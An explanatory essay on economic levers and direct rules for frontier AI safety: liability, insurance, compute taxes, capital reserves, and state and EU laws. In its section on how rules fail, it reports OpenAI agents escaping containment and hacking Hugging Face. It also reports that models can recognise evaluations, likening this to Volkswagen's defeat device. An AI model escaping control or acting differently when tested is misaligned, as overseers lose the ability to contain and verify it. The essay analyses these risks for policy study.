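# Economic levers for AI safety: liability, insurance, compute pricing and capital reserves

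## Charging for risk instead of prescribing conduct

An economic lever changes what risk costs a company but lets the company choose its own precautions. In AI policy, the term covers legal liability for harm, insurance premiums, prices on computing power, and financial reserves like those banks must hold. The usual alternative is a direct rule, or behavioural mandate, which is a legal duty to do or avoid something specific, such as testing a model before release. Governments can apply either kind of measure to frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Both rest on the premise that these companies may spend too little on safety if left alone.

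### Why a developer may take too little care

Suppose a developer runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident with $50 billion of damage. A safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5% and cost $200 million a year. (These figures are invented.) Expected harm, the damage multiplied by its probability, would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million. The safeguard is worth buying because it would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year for $200 million.

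The developer may still not buy the safeguard. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers and perhaps a settlement or two, the safeguard saves it $25 million a year but costs $200 million. It pays for itself only if the developer would bear at least four-fifths of the damage. The damage that others bear is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 with examples such as factory smoke (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*), and he proposed taxes to add the missing cost to the price.

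Many AI failures harm the company's own customers. A chatbot that makes things up annoys the people who pay for it, and the company that fixes the fault gains customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition should produce a good deal of safety work on frequent accidents that hurt customers, but much less on rare catastrophes that hurt strangers, because protection against a rare catastrophe gives no reliable edge in the market. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is also rather weak. It consists mainly of press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.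 But the reasoning seems sound to me, because competition rewards companies only for preventing harms that customers can see.

The market rewards safety that customers can see, and the case for outside pressure is strongest where safety is hidden from them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the model, competition pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit. Developers' ignorance of the risks is probably not the main problem. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm inside these two leading developers, drawing on more than two dozen sources.

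The race for market share adds a separate pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its retreat this way. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also conceded that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it worried about the next, more demanding level.

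*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the two pressures separately in a mathematical model. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before they get there. Under a common limit on that share, they take 69 months and the chance drops to 4.1%.

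The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not evidence about real risk. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk, averaged over the order in which the two pressures are removed, and the hazard that each lab imposes on the others explains the rest. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest's share is 44%. A charge that made each lab pay for all the hazard it adds would therefore close only part of the gap, unless it also reduced the prize. Gan counts only the labs' own losses, so harm to everyone else would be additional.

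*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to take the race between developers seriously. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, which is a caution for anyone hoping to steer developers by price. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The findings about opponents and falling behind come from exploratory analyses of 338 people, after the planned hypotheses had failed, and players in a short game are a poor proxy for companies with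 finance departments.

### Two kinds of remedy

The simplest solution in the invented example is a direct rule that compels the developer to buy the safeguard, which leaves society $50 million a year better off. But if the safeguard cost $300 million, the same rule would waste $50 million a year, and a regulator who did not know the cost could not tell. This is a realistic worry, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

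A charge equal to expected harm would let the developer decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard reduced the charge from $500 million a year to $250 million, the developer would buy it at $200 million but not at $300 million. Someone would still have to estimate the harm, and the charge would not prohibit any conduct. Faivre and Cen point out that a firm may treat a tax as a fee and carry on for as long as paying it is profitable.

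The four levers charge for risk at different points. Liability makes a developer pay the people its system has harmed. Strict liability applies however careful the developer was, while negligence applies only if the developer took less care than a reasonable party would have.

Insurance moves the cost of an accident to an insurer in return for a premium. If the premium is risk-based, it falls when the insured company becomes safer, so a safeguard can save the company money even if no accident occurs. The danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

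A capital requirement makes a company fund itself partly with its owners' money, which can absorb losses. The amount required is proportional to the company's risks. Banks already face such requirements. An AI developer with riskier models would have to commit more of its owners' money, some of which could compensate victims if the models caused harm.

Unlike the other levers, a price on computing power charges for an input rather than for danger itself. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to count than the harm the model might do. A tax on it would be Pigouvian if the rate equalled the harm that one more unit does to others, but a government could also set a rough fee and accept the error.

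### When the bill arrives, and what it covers

Liability takes effect after harm, while premiums, capital requirements, compute prices and most direct rules take effect before it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal measures this way. A restaurant must pass an inspection before it opens, and a hotel without sprinklers may be fined whether or not it ever burns. An accident victim, by contrast, sues after the damage is done. The threat of a lawsuit can still change conduct beforehand, provided that the company expects to be sued and to have something to lose.

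Charging only after harm occurs has an advantage when a state does not know how dangerous something is, such as an exposed live wire, because an injury provides evidence. The drawback is that the person responsible may be unable to pay for the harm. In Shavell's example, an act worth 50 to the person who commits it has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of paying for the harm deters only people with assets of at least 500, whereas a certain charge of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. A catastrophe of the kind in Gan's model would leave every lab unable to pay anything. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

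Measures also differ in whether they affect only the level of care or also the amount of activity. For a driver, care is how cautiously they drive, and activity is how many miles they drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing, security and monitoring, while activity includes how many powerful models it trains, how fast, and how widely it deploys them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that direct rules and negligence mostly govern care and leave activity alone. Strict liability and corrective taxes affect both, because the company pays for whatever harm its precautions fail to prevent.

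In the invented example, a developer that obeys the rule spends $200 million on the safeguard and pays nothing for the remaining $250 million of expected harm. Running a system worth $300 million a year would look worthwhile to the developer, even though it costs society $450 million.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, has the same gap. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, making every racing lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common limit on research.

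### Transparency, gameability and speed

Both economic levers and rules can work in theory but fail in practice. Transparency is how well outsiders can see what a measure charges or requires, and why. A parking meter shows its rate to any passer-by, but a car insurance premium comes from a formula the driver never sees, so two neighbours with similar cars may not know why one pays more.

Gameability is how easily a developer can lower the charge, or pass the rule, without lowering the risk. A parent who insures a teenager's car as if the parent were the main driver gets a lower premium, but the risk is the same because the teenager still does most of the driving. Gameability depends heavily on what is measured. Faivre and Cen consider a tax credit for AI companies that compensate artists. A credit based on the total paid encourages a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number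 of artists encourages many tiny payments. Some precautions cannot be measured at all. In Shavell's example, no court can check how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, so a standard of care cannot include it, but a driver who must pay for every accident still has a reason to look. Insurance can also be gamed. Trout notes cases in which insurers encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

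The speed of a measure depends on how long it takes to set up and how long a change in risk then takes to change the developer's costs. A town can put up a stop sign in a few weeks, and a driver who ignores it may get a ticket the same day. A driver who becomes more careful may have to wait until the next annual renewal for a cheaper insurance policy. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are quick to set up because tax offices and auditors already exist and the US Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority. How quickly the developer's costs then change depends on how often someone remeasures the risk. An insurer that revised its premium once a year would do so only once during the 18 months that Gan's racing labs need.

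## When a charge works better than a rule

In the invented example, a charge did better than a rule because the developer knew what its safeguard cost and the regulator did not. The result carries over to real developers only if four premises hold:

- Developers know more than regulators about risks and precautions.
- A charge can track the risk.
- Developers respond to the charge.
- The charge reaches them before the harm is irreversible.

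### Four premises and their weak points

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) relies on versions of all four to argue that strict liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He argues that government agencies understand the technology less well than the companies that train the models, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules can spread established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe, so an agency cannot require companies to use a method that does so. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for such a method. A negligence rule gives it much less reason, because it can avoid paying by following established practice.

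If nobody knows how to make such systems safe, though, a developer may know far more about its own model than any regulator does and still badly misjudge the chance of a catastrophe.

Of these charges, liability most plausibly tracks risk. A developer with a more dangerous system can expect to pay more, and no official has to measure the danger. Weil contrasts this with climate change. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, it is hard to estimate how much one training run adds to the risk, but easier to trace harm to a system after it happens.

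A charge loses much of its advantage over a rule when the catastrophe has never happened, because someone has to estimate the odds in advance. Weitzman (1974) points out in *Prices vs. Quantities* that setting the right price takes exactly the same information as setting the right quantity. If officials put the odds of a catastrophe ten times too low, the charge will be ten times too low. Weil correctly replies that a jury deciding after a smaller failure will know more than a regulator who had to decide before it, but the jury has that knowledge only after the failure.

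Developers may also fail to respond to a correctly set charge. Trout suggests that a company may expect a government bailout, its founders may be overconfident, or its managers may care mostly about short-term profit. Overconfidence weakens a rule less, because a founder who thinks a catastrophe is impossible will ignore a 1% chance of paying damages but still has to run a test that the law requires. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurers are probably more cautious than founders, and the company must pay the premium as soon as it deploys the system.

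Weil argues that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature could make them more careful today by settling the law before the first big case. He concedes that liability works badly if there are unlikely to be "warning shots", failures that reveal a much larger danger but are small enough for the company to pay for. A developer that expects no such failure before the ruinous one has little reason to fear liability.

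The premises about tracking and timing are hard to satisfy together. A charge based on actual harm can be accurate but comes late, and charging earlier means relying on a forecast.

### Four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation

The four considerations in Shavell's comparison, published in 1984, are knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into mathematical form. Society wants to minimise

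x + p(x) × h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue after an accident and y is the company's assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose the $50 billion accident had an 80% chance of leading to a lawsuit, and the developer had assets of $30 billion. Its expected payment after an accident would be $24 billion. Cutting the annual chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% would save the developer $120 million a year, less than the $200 million the safeguard costs. If the accident did $100 billion of damage instead, the safeguard would be worth $500 million a year to society but still only $120 million to the developer.

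The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones, so it sets a single standard that suits the average. This standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation works better than liability when companies pose similar risks, are unlikely to be sued, or have few assets, and liability works better otherwise.

A regulator of frontier AI could know more about each company than the model assumes. An agency that oversees thousands of dry cleaners cannot study each one, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their regulator could write different terms for each. It may also have information that the developers lack, such as government intelligence about groups that want biological weapons. An extension of the model covers this case. Part of the harm depends on a company's own circumstances, which only the company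 knows, and part is common to all companies and known only to the regulator. If companies underestimate the common part, they take even less care under liability.

Ability to pay divides AI harms sharply. A large developer could compensate the victims of most ordinary accidents but not those of a catastrophe.

Companies are likely to escape a lawsuit when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the harm is spread so widely that no one victim has much reason to sue. Weil expects AI harms to be fairly traceable, but he gives an exception. Suppose Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and an OpenAI system then causes an accident. Meta contributed to the risk, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. A charge that depends on lawsuits therefore misses some of the harm companies cause by speeding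 up the race.

Administrative cost matters less in AI than in most industries. Liability requires lawyers, courts and much of the litigants' time, as Shavell notes in his survey of accident law. But *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) shows that negligence saves on enforcement because courts examine conduct only after harm, whereas inspectors ordinarily check it whether or not harm has occurred. The saving is large when there are millions of drivers to check, but with only a few AI companies it is trivial compared with possible damage of billions of dollars.

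Shavell concluded that the law is broadly sensible in using liability for everyday accidents and direct constraints for serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. If an AI agent ruins a client's accounts, there is a known victim and a defendant who can pay. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, liability would work only if the developer's better knowledge of the risk made up for its inability to pay. That seems unlikely, because the company has little financial reason to use that knowledge to prevent losses it will never bear.

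### Setting a price or setting a quantity

Weitzman compared setting a price with fixing a quantity, such as a cap on pollution or a minimum amount of safety. He observed that economists tend to prefer prices and other people direct limits, and he thought economic theory gave little support for a general preference either way. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could reach the same result with either method. The choice matters because the regulator has to act before it knows what precautions will cost.

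Testing before release is an example, again with invented numbers. The regulator believes that, at ten weeks, one more week of testing would cost the developer $100 million in delay and prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it concludes that ten weeks is the right amount. It can either require ten weeks or charge the developer $100 million for each week of testing short of fifteen. Under the charge, the developer will keep testing until another week costs more than $100 million.

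Suppose also that the cost of another week rises by $10 million with each week of testing. If every week then turns out to cost $20 million more than the regulator thought, a developer facing the charge stops at eight weeks, while one facing the rule still tests for ten. Which is better depends on how fast the harm grows as testing shrinks. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

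Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here Δ is the expected gain, in money, from using the price instead of the limit, so the limit is better when Δ is negative. The variance σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If the estimate is off by $20 million in either direction, the variance is 400, counting in millions. C″ is how much marginal cost rises with each unit, 10 in this example. B″ is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each unit. It is negative because each further week of testing prevents less harm than the one before.

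If damage rises gently, B″ might be −2. Then Δ = 400 × 8 / 200 = 16, and the charge is better by $16 million on average. If damage rises steeply, B″ might be −40. Then Δ = 400 × (−30) / 200 = −60, and the rule is better by $60 million. The reason is visible in what happens after the cost increase:

| | Damage rises gently | Damage rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal testing at the higher cost | 8.3 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
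| Testing under the charge | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Testing under the rule | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Loss under the charge, compared with the ideal | $0.7 million | $64 million |
| Loss under the rule, compared with the ideal | $16.7 million | $4 million |

A price works better than a rule when marginal cost rises faster than marginal damage. The regulator's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it reduces the expected benefit of both equally.

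A charge can do worse than a rule when costs and benefits rise and fall together, as they may well do in AI. A model that turns out unexpectedly powerful is both more expensive to hold back and more dangerous to release. Suppose each $20 million rise in the weekly cost of testing came with a $10 million rise in the harm that a week of testing prevents. By Weitzman's corrected formula, the charge's $16 million advantage in the gentle case would become a $4 million disadvantage, because the developer would cut testing on the models that most needed it.

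### Thresholds, and where AI fits the model badly

Now suppose that nine weeks of testing would find a flaw that leads to catastrophe, but anything shorter would miss it. Around nine weeks, B″ and Δ are both enormously negative. If a charge leads the developer to stop at eight weeks, the catastrophe happens, while a rule requiring ten weeks prevents it and wastes only one week of testing. Weitzman's own example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A price per flight would draw in the cheapest planes but perhaps too few, so ordering airlines to supply planes would clearly be better, even though it would be wasteful.

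He also noticed that the formula is lopsided. A price can go badly wrong if damage rises steeply. The same can happen if marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the price then changes the amount of precaution enormously. A price is overwhelmingly better than a limit only in a narrow set of circumstances. A planner who is unsure of both slopes therefore has some reason to choose the limit, to avoid a terrible mistake.

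But the argument from thresholds holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and twenty weeks, each extra week of testing would reduce the expected harm by the same amount, so B″ would be zero and the charge would be better by $20 million. Evidence that a particular model is close to a dangerous capability strengthens the case for a limit, but the mere possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to decide in favour of one.

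AI also fits the model badly because Weitzman assumed a quantity that a regulator could measure, and there is no accepted unit of AI safety. He discussed a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to measure the pollutant that seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Prices start at a disadvantage there, and also in AI, because it is much easier for an inspector to establish whether a developer ran a test than how dangerous its model is.

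The structure of the AI industry also gives prices less of an advantage than they would have elsewhere. When many producers have unrelated costs, a single price leads those with cheap precautions to take more of them than those with expensive ones. But a handful of AI developers using similar chips and methods will tend to face the same unexpected changes in cost, which brings the industry closer to Weitzman's case of a single producer.

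Under Weitzman's quantity limit, a company can choose the cheapest way to comply. Many direct rules also prescribe the method, which can waste money. This difference between his limits and actual rules favours economic levers.

Weitzman's formula also assumes that errors around the planned amount are small and that the regulator cannot revise its decision for some period. If regulators could adjust instantly, prices and limits would perform equally well. Rapid progress in AI makes the choice more important, because a price or a limit can be out of date within months. In a later paper, Weitzman modeled companies that learn their future costs two full periods before the regulator does. A fixed price or a fixed quantity still did better than letting companies save permits or borrow future ones, and the original formula still mattered for choosing between price and quantity.

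### Using rules and liability together

Governments often use both kinds of measure at once. American drug makers must test a drug before they can sell it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. One reason for combining the two, according to Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, is that under negligence a company has to guess how much care a court will later demand, and the guess distorts its choices. This reason does not depend on bankruptcy.

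Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts expected harm from $250 million to $210 million, for a net gain to society of $10 million. Without the precaution, the developer sees a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent after an accident, so its expected liability is $125 million. If courts are so unpredictable that the precaution lowers this chance only to 48%, expected liability falls to about $101 million. The developer does not buy the precaution, because the $24 million saving is less than the price. If courts are more predictable and the chance falls to 30%, expected liability drops to $63 million and the developer buys it. The developer would buy it even if it prevented only $10 million of harm, which is $20 million less than it costs.

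Great uncertainty about the legal standard leads people to take too little care, and slight uncertainty leads them to take too much. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, because the first courts to hear a case would have little science or precedent to guide them. Courts hearing the first frontier AI cases would be in much the same position.

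A minimum safety standard raises the level of care that a company expects courts to demand on average, because the company knows no court will accept less than the minimum. The company therefore takes more care, which helps if it was taking too little and makes matters worse if it was already taking too much. The minimum should usually be below the ideal level of care. Companies will exceed the minimum to protect themselves in court, so setting it at the ideal level would lead them to take too much care.

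Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that the original proof uses the average harm from all accidents when it should use the average from only those for which the court finds the company liable. They fix the proof by assuming that courts set damages at the harm the company should have expected, rather than the harm that occurred, and that the chance of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's standard uncertain. They call both assumptions mild, but the one about damages is less so for AI, where the actual harm from an accident might be thousands of times the average.

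The argument also applies only to negligence. Under the strict liability that Weil favours, a company pays for the harm it causes even if a court thinks its precautions were adequate, so it doesn't have to guess what standard of care the court will apply. There are still other reasons to combine liability with regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone can be inefficient when victims cannot be fully compensated, as when they die. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue for a different combination, in which complying with safety standards sometimes reduces or removes a company's liability if its innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company.

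Shavell's model also supports a lower minimum standard when companies are liable for harm, but only if the threat of damages makes some of them do more than the minimum. If lawsuits are unlikely enough or companies' assets are small enough, liability adds nothing, and the standard should be as strict as if nobody could sue. AI developers do not have enough money to pay for catastrophic harm, so their liability is a poor reason for a legislature to relax its safety rules.

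## Direct rules for AI developers, and certification in exchange for legal protection

Most safety laws for frontier AI require developers to disclose their precautions but let them choose which ones to take. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating conduct, because it requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks they find.

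### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state its own risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. An earlier bill would have required extensive testing before launch and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

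The milder law is a response to the regulator's ignorance, which is the main weakness of rules in Shavell's model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits may act too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and has the state collect evidence about how well they work. The public sees only some of this evidence because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

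New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. It requires large developers to register with the state and publish a safety framework. Incident reports will be secret there too, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

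| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

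A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a $600 million fine in Europe, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's maximum for a repeat violation at $3 million. Suppose both laws required the $200 million safeguard from the invented example. A developer that cared only about money, and was sure to be caught, would buy the safeguard under the European law but pay the fine under New York's. A rule with a small fine works much like a badly set charge, unless the regulator can also stop the company from operating.

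### Proposals for mandatory testing and a waiting period

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The US government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

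In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a broader federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

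Unlike most direct rules, this one would govern how fast a company develops AI. No payment would buy an exemption.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are rough because they are medians of wide ranges from a forecasting model. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

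Anthropic has also postponed the training of its next models by at least six weeks. Although this is longer than a 14-day wait, Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. A regulator that measured a slowdown by the dates of training runs would badly overestimate it.

The effect of the waiting period also depends on which improvements trigger it. Lifland's estimates assume that every small improvement does, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under Amodei's version, a developer could avoid the wait by making a series of upgrades that are each too small to count.

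Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer a law to waiting alone. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that leading American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead. A law is the usual remedy for the collective action problem that Anthropic blames in its own safety policy, so the commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong.

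California may act first. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends safety standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature would still have to pass these measures.

### How rules fail

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incident reporting is meant to reveal events like this, but California said this one did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

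New York's law has a similar weakness. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that hurts nobody would have to qualify on some other ground.

The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. If an agent escapes and someone stops it before it does any such damage, the definition does not cover the escape. A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But developers can still most easily leave out the near misses from which a regulator would learn most about the next accident.

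With a wider definition, an agency may receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could probably read a report of every escape from a test environment.

Definitions also decide which models a law covers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. The drafters had not anticipated that models would gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball would instead regulate the company, including all its models and internal practices.

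Even a well-defined test fails if the tested party can recognise it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

Volkswagen's deception began with its 2009 models and lasted about six years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by testing the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and published their results in 2014. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on about 482,000 cars. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

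A tax on emissions would have failed in the same way if inspectors had measured the emissions in the same laboratory. The measurement was flawed, and a tax depends on accurate measurement as much as a rule does.

AI models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a model can learn to detect them without anyone at the developer intending it. A developer could therefore pass a mandatory test honestly and still release a dangerous model. The remedy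 that worked on Volkswagen was to measure the cars in ordinary use, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models after release and inside the company.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a difficult case for Amodei because the FAA, the agency he wants to copy, certified it in March 2017. The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software could originally move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

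In a 2016 Boeing survey, taken while certification was under way, 39% of the respondents who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Investigators for the US House of Representatives published the survey in 2020. Delegation uses the engineers who know the aircraft best, but those engineers depend on the company for their careers. The FAA also could not easily check the work, because it had delegated it partly for lack of staff.

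### What rules achieved that charges did not

Both scandals also show that regulators can stop a product outright, which a charge cannot do. Volkswagen spent more than a year explaining away the road tests, and confessed only when American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. Three days after the second Boeing crash, the FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the country, and it kept them grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed the software. A higher insurance premium or the prospect of lawsuits would have let airlines keep flying the planes if they thought the flights were worth the cost.

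Rules have also changed products when existing taxes gave companies no reason to change them. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new American cars emit roughly 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Federal emission standards forced much of this improvement, including the spread of the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases. The United States taxed petrol throughout this period, but drivers paid the same tax per gallon whether or not their cars had converters. A tax on each car's measured pollution might have worked as well, but the country never tried one.

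These successes relied on knowledge that AI regulators mostly lack. Chemists could measure nitrogen oxides, and engineers knew fairly soon what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. For now, the power to stop an AI release is therefore more useful than the power to prescribe a safe design.

### Private certifiers with public licences

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way to regulate AI when governments lack the technical knowledge to do it themselves. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that missed the targets. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei's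 June essay mentions the approach as an alternative to testing by an agency.

The scheme works best if the government can count failures. The government can check within weeks whether a chatbot meets a target for errors, but a private regulator that allowed a 1% annual chance of catastrophe would most likely go decades without one.

Ball's version is voluntary. Private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the ordinary liability for injuring others, when customers misused their models. Several certifiers would compete, each with its own methods. Ball wrote the proposal as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such certifiers, and later joined OpenAI.

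Fathom sponsored a bill of this kind in California, SB 813. It became law in September 2026, after lawmakers had removed almost all of its legal protection:

- In March 2025, certification was a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.
- By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.
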